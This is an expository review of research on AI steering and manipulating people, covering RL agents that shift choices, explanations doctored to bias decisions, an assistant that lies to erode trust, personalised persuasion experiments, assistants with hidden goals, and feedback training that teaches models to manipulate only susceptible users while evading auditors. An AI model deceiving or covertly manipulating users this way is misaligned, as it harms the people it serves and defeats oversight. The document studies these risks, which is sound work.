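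The profit-seeking agent repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. If someone invested very little early on, it sent back as much as 75 per cent to encourage them. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than the fairness-seeking agent or a trustee that repaid at random. The fairness-seeking agent, tested on 155 people, left the smallest gap between the players' earnings. It too began by building trust, because when someone invests fewer than 5 of their 20 units, no repayment can make the round's earnings equal. The same model of investors could therefore be used to exploit people or to treat them fairly, depending only on what the second agent was rewarded for.

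Covariate shift could have spoiled all three experiments, because the agents created situations unlike the ordinary play the networks had learned from, but the damage was limited. In the two-square task, the agent's success rate was 76.4 per cent against its own network and 70 per cent against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test. They kept their networks small partly to reduce errors in unfamiliar situations. The training data for the go/no-go and trust games also helped, because it already included random variation in what the agent would later control. If the first attempt fails, the researchers propose adding the new data, retraining the model and trying again, which they conjecture will often converge on the desired behaviour.

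Steering weakens much more when the agent is trained on the wrong model of the chooser. The team also trained an agent against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This agent steered Q-learning programs to the target 73 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect, but managed only 58 per cent against the network trained on human choices. The agent trained for humans managed 55 per cent against Q-learning.

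### The choice engineering competition

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice can influence people more effectively than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants had to allocate 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 rounds to get people to choose one option as often as possible. The static track accepted fixed schedules, and the dynamic track accepted programs that could react to each choice.

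In Dan and Loewenstein's own simulations, which used Q-learning programs in place of people, schedules designed with the correct model reached 64 per cent if fixed in advance and 70 per cent if they reacted. Schedules designed with a wrong model reached 53 and 52 per cent respectively. Both did worse than the 55 per cent reached by a naive plan that used no model and put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end.

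More than 3,500 people recruited online took part in the real competition. A fixed schedule based on CATIE, a model developed by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev, won the static track. CATIE combines several habits of human choice, such as repeating the last action, following trends and exploring. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method of shaping behaviour in the task. Hebrew University's announcement, *Beyond intuition* (2025), adds that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

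However, the highest score in the whole competition came from an entry with no fitted model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which won the dynamic track with 69.8 per cent. This paper's claims are compatible with the organisers' if the organisers' conclusion is about the static track, as their earlier preprint was.

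RaCaS works by giving people a pattern to discover. Every second choice of the target is rewarded during the first 11 rounds, then every third, then every fourth, and every fifth between rounds 41 and 60, after which rewards become more frequent again. The pattern stops if the participant tries the other option, and resumes only when they commit to the target again. RaCaS places the other option's rewards in rounds when the participant is expected to stay with the target, or leaves them for the last few rounds. Two doctoral students designed RaCaS. One of them writes in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from trying out schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they thought they had worked out the logic.

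The rule reinforces itself because the less often people try the other option, the more of its rewards the program can hide, so the option looks worse when they do try it. Participants earned about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28.

### The model or the feedback loop

RaCaS used a few instructions and the agent that Dezfouli's team trained used two neural networks, but they reached almost the same result in the same task. Comparing these results with those from the static track gives a rough idea of how much a mathematical model adds and how much feedback adds.

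| Share of choices for the target | Designed from psychological rules | Designed with a mathematical model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | about 64% (static entry by the RaCaS team) | about 65% (CATIE) |
| Reacts to each choice | 69.8% (RaCaS) | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) |

The figure for CATIE is estimated from its reported distance behind RaCaS. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's own static entry did not differ significantly from the winner, so the organisers' claim about intuition can hold only for intuitive schedules as a group, not for the best of them. The 70 per cent figure comes from a separate experiment with different participants.

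Reacting to each choice added about 5 percentage points in either column, while replacing a good psychological rule with a mathematical model added almost nothing. Feedback is not enough on its own, however, because it provides only what the person has just done, and the program also needs a correct model of what they will do next. Dan and Loewenstein's reactive schedule had full feedback but a wrong model, and it scored 52 per cent. RaCaS is built on the assumption that people like patterns and rarely leave an option while a pattern is unfolding. This assumption is a crude policy model, even though nobody fitted it to data.

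An experiment that kept the feedback and changed the model supports this reading. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. The students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was correct 75 per cent of the time. Then it planned its lies using a model of how the team's trust would change after each right or wrong answer. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate member if that person was also wrong.

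Twelve teams faced an assistant whose model of trust came from the psychological literature, and 13 faced one with a neural network trained on earlier teams. The network-based assistant lowered scores significantly. The other assistant's effect was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two was significant. The comparison is imperfect because the assistants also had different goals and looked a different number of rounds ahead. In the version published in 2026, Musaffar and colleagues note that the psychological model was not far behind the network at predicting trust. A modest difference in how well models predict people can therefore accompany a larger difference in how well assistants steer them, as Xie's simulations would lead one to expect.

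So the shop could gain a good deal just by watching shoppers and reacting. To lower the price whenever a shopper moves to close the page, it needs only the correct belief that a person about to leave may stay for a discount, not a neural network. A detailed model becomes more valuable when the right response is hard to guess, or when the shop has no chance to react.

### Manipulated explanations

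In the trivia game, the assistant gave false answers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin instead changed only the reasons the AI gave for its answers.

Participants in Li and Yin's study judged, with the help of an AI, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. For each case they saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it. Li and Yin first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to such explanations, and trained a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65 to 79 per cent of the time.

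The method for manipulating an explanation started from random scores and adjusted them step by step in whichever direction made the network more likely to predict the target decision. A penalty kept the scores consistent with the AI's recommendation. The method did not require access to the AI itself.

In the first test, the explanations were meant to make people's decisions less fair. In the income task, they pushed people to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. In the reoffending task, they pushed people to say that black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. In both these tasks and in judging bias, new participants who saw these explanations made significantly more unfair decisions than those who saw standard ones, on at least one of two measures of unfairness. The effect on judgements of toxicity was marginal. Explanations designed to make people accept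 good recommendations and reject bad ones improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people already did well.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. However, the ratings show only that people were no less satisfied, and someone told to look for manipulation might still find it.

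Li and Yin shifted people's judgements of bias with a model that was only 65 per cent accurate, while much more accurate forecasters in Xie's simulations misjudged the effect of a change. One likely reason is that Li and Yin hid or exaggerated random parts of some explanations before recording people's responses, so their training data included the effects of changing an explanation. The steering was open-loop and impersonal. Everyone in a group who judged the same case saw the same explanation, and the model had no information about the person reading it.

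### Who is susceptible, and how an auditor could tell

These methods influence some people much more than others. Some RaCaS participants chose the target almost every time, while others chose it less than half the time. In *Attractor Inversion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues use the two-square and go/no-go tasks again to study what happens inside a model of the person during manipulation, and whether they can predict whom the manipulation will affect.

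They fit a network with only four internal units to people's choices and study its *attractors*, the states in which it settles. For example, if one repeatedly feeds the network the same event, such as choosing a particular square and getting nothing, its preference between the squares drifts and then stops at a fixed point. In ordinary play, this point was −0.24 on a log-odds scale, which corresponds to choosing one of the squares 44 per cent of the time. Under the manipulating agent it was 1.11, or 75 per cent. George and colleagues conclude that the agent changes the pattern to which people's behaviour returns, rather than pushing them one choice at a time.

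A person's attractors before the manipulation also predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. This is far stronger than most of the correlations in the previous section, and accounts for 36 per cent of the variation between people. The people who resisted, who also happened to make up 36 per cent of the total, had been close to indifferent between the options at the start.

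The correlation may be less impressive than it looks. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, then anyone whose starting point was measured too low by chance will appear to have moved a long way. A slope of −1 would mean that where people ended up was unrelated to where they began, and George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86, which is close to that. On this reading, the agent brings most people to a similar place, so those who start furthest from it move the most.

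George and colleagues turn their finding into a method for detecting manipulation. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log of choices and rewards, calculate the fixed point for an unrewarded choice, and flag users whose fixed point has drifted outside the range found in natural behaviour. The auditor would not need access to the platform's algorithm.

Detecting steering from such drift would require the logs, which the platform holds, and a reference group of people whom nobody is steering, which may be hard to find among the users of a large service. Individual estimates may also be noisy, since the small networks that Ji-An and colleagues used needed at least 500 choices per person before they outperformed conventional models. A drift could also have causes other than steering, such as a change of taste, and its size would not measure the harm. In the go/no-go task, George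 and colleagues found that one attractor changed sign, from −2.81 to 1.32, yet the agent that Dezfouli's team built for this task caused only about two extra errors per person.

George and colleagues propose this calculation as a way to identify people at risk before any manipulation begins, but a manipulator could use it too. A company, for example, could run it on its own logs to decide whom to target.

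### From one-cent choices to real ones

Most of these experiments gave the steering program unusually favourable conditions. Participants had no strong preference between the left and right squares, no information except what the program gave them, and little reason to resist. They received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward, so a RaCaS participant who stuck to the target earned 3 or 4 cents less than one who divided their choices evenly. A shopper about to spend a month's savings on a coat will probably think harder, and can look in another shop.

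Attempts to influence people outside the laboratory have had much weaker effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, which put the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. Its designers accept that the laboratory may not reflect the complexity of real decisions, but point out that they chose many details of the rule arbitrarily, so a better-tuned version might have a larger effect.

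Musaffar's team think their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because it requires immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. But the students relied on that feedback too. They saw the correct answer after every round and trusted the assistant less as its errors mounted, though the harm was already done by then. A patient or an investor might not find out for years that the advice was bad.

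Unlike the researchers, companies can observe the same people for years and test changes on them directly, so they have less need of a model that extrapolates correctly. An effect too small for any one user to notice may still be valuable to a company when it applies to millions of users, and *performative power*, a measure discussed later, is designed to capture this. The experiments show that a program can learn from some people's choices how to shift the choices of others, and that the shift can be large when little is at stake. They don't provide a reliable estimate of how large it would be for purchases, votes or medical decisions.

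The steering experiments also don't show whether it helps to know the individual, because none compared a model of the particular person with a model of people in general. The agents had information only about what someone had done in the past few minutes of a game, and Li and Yin's explanations were not adjusted even to that. Researchers have made the comparison for persuasion by conversation, where they can give a language model facts about some participants but not others and see whose minds it changes.

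## Whether personal knowledge makes persuasion stronger

To measure what personal knowledge adds to persuasion, a researcher has to compare an AI that has information about each person with the same AI arguing for the same thing without that information. Several well-known studies use a different comparison, such as a human opponent or a message written for the wrong kind of person, which makes their main figures larger.

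In an invented example, half of an audience cares mostly about money and the other half mostly about fairness. An argument about money moves the people who care about money 8 points towards a policy, and everyone else 4 points. An argument about fairness does the reverse, and a general argument moves everyone 7 points. A persuader who always picks the right argument for each person gains 8 points, only 1 more than with the general argument. A persuader who picks the right one with probability q gains 8q + 4(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 7 only if q is above 0.75, so someone with a less accurate model of the audience would do better to use the general argument. But a researcher who compared only the right argument with the wrong one would find a difference of 4 points and might conclude that personal knowledge is very powerful.

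More generally, if τᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i, the most that personal knowledge can add to the choice of message is

(average over people of their largest τᵢ(m)) − (largest average effect of any single message)

If one message works best on everybody, this is zero, however much the persuader knows.

### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence that personal data helps persuasion comes from a set of debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people and gave each a side to argue on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated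 their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 per cent compared with a human opponent who had no personal information. It was more persuasive than the human in 64.4 per cent of the cases where they were not equally persuasive. But the 81.2 per cent increase combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, though that could have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts themselves raised the odds by about 49 per cent. That would make GPT-4 with the facts more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60 per cent of the time.

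The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant, with P = 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) changed that figure to P = 0.07 because of a calculation error. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2.9 per cent reduction in the odds to a 127.6 per cent increase, so the results are compatible both with personal information having no effect and with it more than doubling the odds. Each of the two groups had only 150 debates.

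Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those without them. The researchers also compared GPT-4's arguments with and without the facts and found very similar distributions of features such as length, tone and analytical language. If the facts did help GPT-4, they probably influenced which arguments it chose more than how it phrased them.

### Right, wrong and general messages

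An earlier paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), reported that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychology were more influential than "non-personalized" ones. Its seven experiments had 1,788 participants in total. In the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw both and marked on an 11-point scale which was more effective.

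People tended to prefer the advertisement that matched their own personality. In the larger experiment, with 471 people, the standardised effects were 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, with none for agreeableness. An effect of 0.29 means that a person one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extravert's advertisement by 0.29 standard deviations more. But the alternative was always an advertisement aimed at the opposite personality, so the experiment does not show that a matched advertisement would beat a good general one.

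Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no significant difference. Research on political advertising has had similar results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their openness to experience. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove this advantage.

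*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included the missing comparison. Its 8,587 American participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written for one of four political positions. For some people GPT-4 used between one and nine of their real facts, for others it used false ones, and for a third group it simply wrote the most persuasive message it could. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people towards the position, compared with the control group.

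| Position | General message | Tailored to the person's facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the difference between the general and the correctly tailored messages could have been chance (P = 0.226), but on China and NATO the general message was significantly better. In the NATO row, correctly tailored messages beat those that did not fit the person by 4.7 points. A study comparing only those two would have reported a large benefit from personal data, even though the general message beat both.

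Additional facts did not help much either. Each one added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may depend little on who is listening, and cite earlier findings that political messages affect different groups in broadly similar ways. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have had a wrong or stereotyped idea of what people with a given set of facts believe. This is plausible, since demographics alone barely helped models predict an individual's answers in the accuracy studies described earlier.

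Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone experiments, objected in a letter that null results were to be expected when personalising messages with simple demographic facts, and that personalisation needs richer psychological information. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the facts campaigns actually have. They agreed that other methods might show an advantage. The objection is a reasonable argument for testing psychological profiles against general messages, but the iPhone experiments cannot settle it because they had no general advertisement.

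In two later experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg measured donations (*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, 2026). They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 had written half of the appeals. Some appeals addressed the participant's own group, some the opposite group and some no particular group.

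In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to the reader's own group raised no more than general appeals, and appeals tailored to the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored appeals received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, general ones 11.1 per cent and wrongly tailored ones 11.0 per cent. The gain from correct tailoring was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent. The researchers had replaced the human-written appeals and reused GPT-4.5's, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain why the gain appeared only in the second experiment. People in that experiment rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's general appeals at 4.94 out of 7, its correctly tailored ones at 4.93 and its wrongly tailored ones at 4.55.

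### What a file adds to a conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average.

The team tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations, along with the same kinds of opinions and explanations and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model used all this information to score candidate replies, and the participant saw the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

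Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This is a reliable gain but a small one, about 5 per cent of the effect, and no single method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Other changes added more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
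| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

The rows have slightly different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable. These results do not contradict the GPT-4 debates, because the interval in the corrected debate study includes effects close to zero. 300 debates would have been far too few to detect a gain of this size.

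An AI that is given no file on a person still learns a good deal about them from the conversation. Someone who objects that a policy is too expensive has revealed what they care about, and the model can respond in its next message. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a file adds to what the person says anyway. Reacting to each choice likewise added more than a fitted model did in the reward games of the previous section. Some of the advantage of conversation, though, must come from having room for more arguments.

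The studies disagree less when they are grouped by what they compared. The large effects come from comparing a personalised AI with a human, or a message matched to the recipient with a mismatched one. Effects were much smaller when a personalised AI was compared with the same AI without personal information. In the *Science* study, the information increased the effect by about 5 per cent. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages had an average effect about a fifth smaller than general ones, though the difference could have been chance. In the debates, the benefit was uncertain. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that differences in how each experiment used personal information may also explain some of the disagreement. The studies also measured different outcomes, and it is easier to get people to prefer one advertisement to another than to change their minds about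 NATO.

### Assistants with hidden goals

Two other studies that often come up in discussions of AI manipulation tested what happens when an assistant has a goal hidden from the user. Neither tested whether a model of the individual makes the assistant more persuasive.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with friends. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with excessive features. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same using a list of established psychological tactics.

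In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the secretly promoting assistant and in 28.3 per cent with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. The list of tactics did not significantly change how often people switched. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

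The assistants differed in their goals and tactics, so the study does not show what personal information would have added. People with lower self-esteem made worse financial decisions, which hints that they are easier to influence. There were weaker signs of the same for people who were more open to experience or trusted AI more. A company could use such information to choose its targets, even if it sent all of them the same message. The formula at the start of this section leaves out that benefit because it assumes the persuader addresses everybody.

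*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes nine experiments that measured real actions as well as beliefs among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In one condition the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In another it had the goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive. A control group instead read information cards that favoured one side.

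Afterwards, participants rated their view again and faced two decisions with real consequences, one about committing in principle and the other about committing money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied with the subject and the country. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful. The measure of success counts any change, including change produced by a sound argument, so it does not measure manipulation alone.

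The DeepMind study varied the model's instructions but not the information it had about each participant. Like Sabour's experiment, it shows that an AI can influence decisions in conversation without an advantage from personal data, but not whether a detailed model of the person would increase that influence.

### Weeks of memory

Nearly all these experiments gave the AI a few facts about a stranger. An assistant that someone uses every day may have months of conversations to draw on, and studies published in 2026 have begun to examine how that affects persuasion.

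In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and in a third, it had no personal information. The models gave advice and had no hidden goal, so the experiment measured trust and reliance, which an operator could exploit, rather than persuasion towards the operator's ends.

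Most of the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. People felt closer to the model and found it more competent over the week, but memory and profiles did not speed this up. After the last session, the researchers showed participants an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. People whose model had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions than people whose model had none, but not more of the impossible ones. The difference for plausible suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests, so it needs repeating.

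On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the advice. The memory group's model had nothing to remember yet but had already been instructed to personalise its answers, so the instructions may have caused the drop. If so, researchers who change the data and the instructions together cannot tell which of them matters. In another exploratory analysis, the rate at which people revealed personal information also grew faster from day to day in the memory group. If that holds up, memory could help an operator build a better model of a person even before it makes the assistant more persuasive.

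In a field experiment, covert persuasion by a familiar AI assistant had very little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a document describing their preferences. During the eight-week test, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally.

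The covert assistant shifted opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study, given to a different group, shifted them by 0.36. The covert assistant had few chances to argue its case, mentioning basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations and never mentioning it to 40 per cent of users. Even for people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open chat. Users nevertheless rated the covert assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

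Velez and colleagues did not compare assistants with and without a history, so their experiment cannot show what the history added. They did use it to predict individual behaviour. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions switched on to estimate how often that person would give the assistant an opening by talking about the right subject. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

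Some systems use information about a person's current state. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations, including those held after the researchers revealed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position 53 per cent of the time when it had the measurements and 26 per cent when it did not.

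These are the largest gains from personal data in any of the experiments described here, but the sample is tiny and the comparison has the same flaw as the first day of the DeepMind study. Only the chatbot that received the measurements was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate would show whether the measurements themselves mattered.

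A persuader would most like to know how a particular person has responded to earlier attempts. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to store this information. Over several years of simulated time, the agent records its past conversations with each persona, the persona's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that have worked, and the concessions the persona has made. This record is much closer to a policy model than a list of demographic facts is, because it links the agent's actions to one individual's reactions. None of the experiments above compared an AI that had such a record of a real person with the same AI without it, so their small effects do not rule out a larger effect from this kind of record.

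### Learning whom to manipulate from approval

An AI can also learn to treat people differently without receiving a profile of anyone. Developers can train a chatbot to produce replies that users approve of, for instance by rewarding it for each thumbs-up. If dishonest replies please some users and annoy most others, a model that can tell these users apart earns the most approval by being dishonest only with those who like such replies.

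Suppose an honest reply earns approval from 60 per cent of all users. A manipulative one earns it from 90 per cent of a susceptible minority, who make up 2 per cent of users, and from 20 per cent of everyone else. The approval rates would be:

- honest with everyone: 0.600
- manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214
- manipulative only with the susceptible: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606

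In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to win it through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating the others properly.

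Telling users apart increased the reward, so training produced a crude model of them inside the language model, though nobody had asked for one. The researchers then tried further safety training and filtering out bad examples with another language model. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can teach a model, not how many real people would fall for it. A related problem has occurred in a real product, GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one aimed at particular users.

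Targeted manipulation would be harder to notice. In the invented example, overall approval rises by only 0.6 percentage points, and an auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two manipulative ones. An auditor who tested the model only with users who were not susceptible would find none.

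## When the ability to predict someone becomes power over them

A *power asymmetry* is a relation in which one party can predict and steer another who cannot do the same in return. For a given kind of choice, A has this advantage over B if:

1. A can estimate how B's choice would change in response to something A might do,
2. A is in a position to do it, and
3. B cannot do both of these things to A.

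A neighbour who knows that someone leaves for work at 7.40 every morning can predict when they will leave but has no power over them, because nothing the neighbour does changes the time. The online shop meets all three conditions. It knows that its notice makes the shopper more likely to buy the coat, and it can show the notice whenever it likes. The shopper has almost no effect on the shop. If one shopper refuses to pay full price, the price stays the same, because thousands of others are looking at the coat. Even a shopper who knew how the shop sets its prices could do little with that knowledge.

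### Spouses, doctors and poker players

Five relationships show which conditions matter.

| Who might have power | Knows more about the other's reactions | Controls what the other sees or is offered | Aims conflict | The other finds it hard to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spouse | No, both know | Both do, in part | Sometimes | Yes |
| A doctor | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes |
| A poker opponent who has studied a player | Yes | In part, through bets | Completely | No |
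| A shop that sets a personal price | Yes | Yes | Over the price | Only if nobody else sells the coat |
| Anyone else, if a person has the only copy of their own twin | No | No | – | – |

Married people often predict each other better than any digital twin could, but both spouses have this knowledge and can act on it. If one of them controls the money, the car and the phone, that spouse can steer the other without learning anything new about them, and the other has few ways to steer back.

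Doctors may know that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. A doctor who knows this can steer a patient by choosing which of the two true statements to make. Most patients don't mind, because the doctor wants them to get better. If the hospital starts paying the doctor for each operation, the doctor has no more power than before, but patients have more reason to fear it.

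A poker player who has noticed that an opponent folds to large bets can win with weak cards by betting large. The two players' aims conflict completely, but the power is limited to one game, played for stakes the opponent chose. It ends when the opponent leaves the table, or finds out and starts calling the bets.

If a person keeps the only copy of their AI twin, it gives nobody else power over them. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writing and internal communications, and let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it. Sharing the agent may have given his staff a little power over him, because an employee could now rehearse a request with it and look for the wording most likely to get him to agree.

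The power in these cases comes from one-sided knowledge and from control over what the other person sees. Whoever holds it is more likely to use it against the other person when their aims conflict, and that person can lose less if they can easily leave.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can steer the people who use it:

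P = max over actions f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over the firm's n users. For each user u, z(u) is some piece of data about them, such as what they buy, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how different the two are, and E averages over chance. P is the largest average change that any of the firm's available actions can cause. (Strictly it is a supremum, which covers cases where no single action has the largest effect.)

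Suppose a service has five users who each say yes or no to an offer, and a changed answer counts as a distance of 1.

| User | Now | After the action | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 |
| 5 | no | no | 0 |

The action's effect is 2/5, or 0.4. If none of the firm's other actions changes more than two answers, the firm's performative power is also 0.4. A manager who looked only at total sales would see no effect, since the number of users who say yes is two both before and after.

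An investigator doesn't have to test every action, because P is at least as large as the effect of any one of them. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the firm knows which action would work best. A firm with a large audience and no data about it could have a high P without knowing how to use it, and could use a policy model to find the best action.

Personalisation raises performative power. Suppose three people make videos that last 10, 14 and 18 minutes, and each would add up to 5 minutes to have a platform promote their video. If the platform promotes only videos of at least 15 minutes, the first maker adds 5 minutes, the second adds 1 and the third adds none, an average of 2. No other single minimum gives a higher average. If the platform can set a separate minimum for each maker, it can demand 15, 19 and 23 minutes, and all three add 5. Hardt and colleagues prove that in a simple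 model of a monopoly, full personalisation always pushes each person to their limit. In practice, a firm would have to know everyone's limit to do this.

A firm can have power in this sense without harming anyone. A map service that sends drivers around an accident, for example, has a good deal of performative power and uses it to their benefit. Hardt and colleagues present a high score as a reason to investigate a firm, and say that any conclusion about harm needs further argument.

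### Learning and steering

A firm can improve its predictions by *learning*, which means studying people as they are, or by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, separate the two by splitting the error a model makes once it is in use:

error in use = error on current behaviour + change in error because the model has altered behaviour

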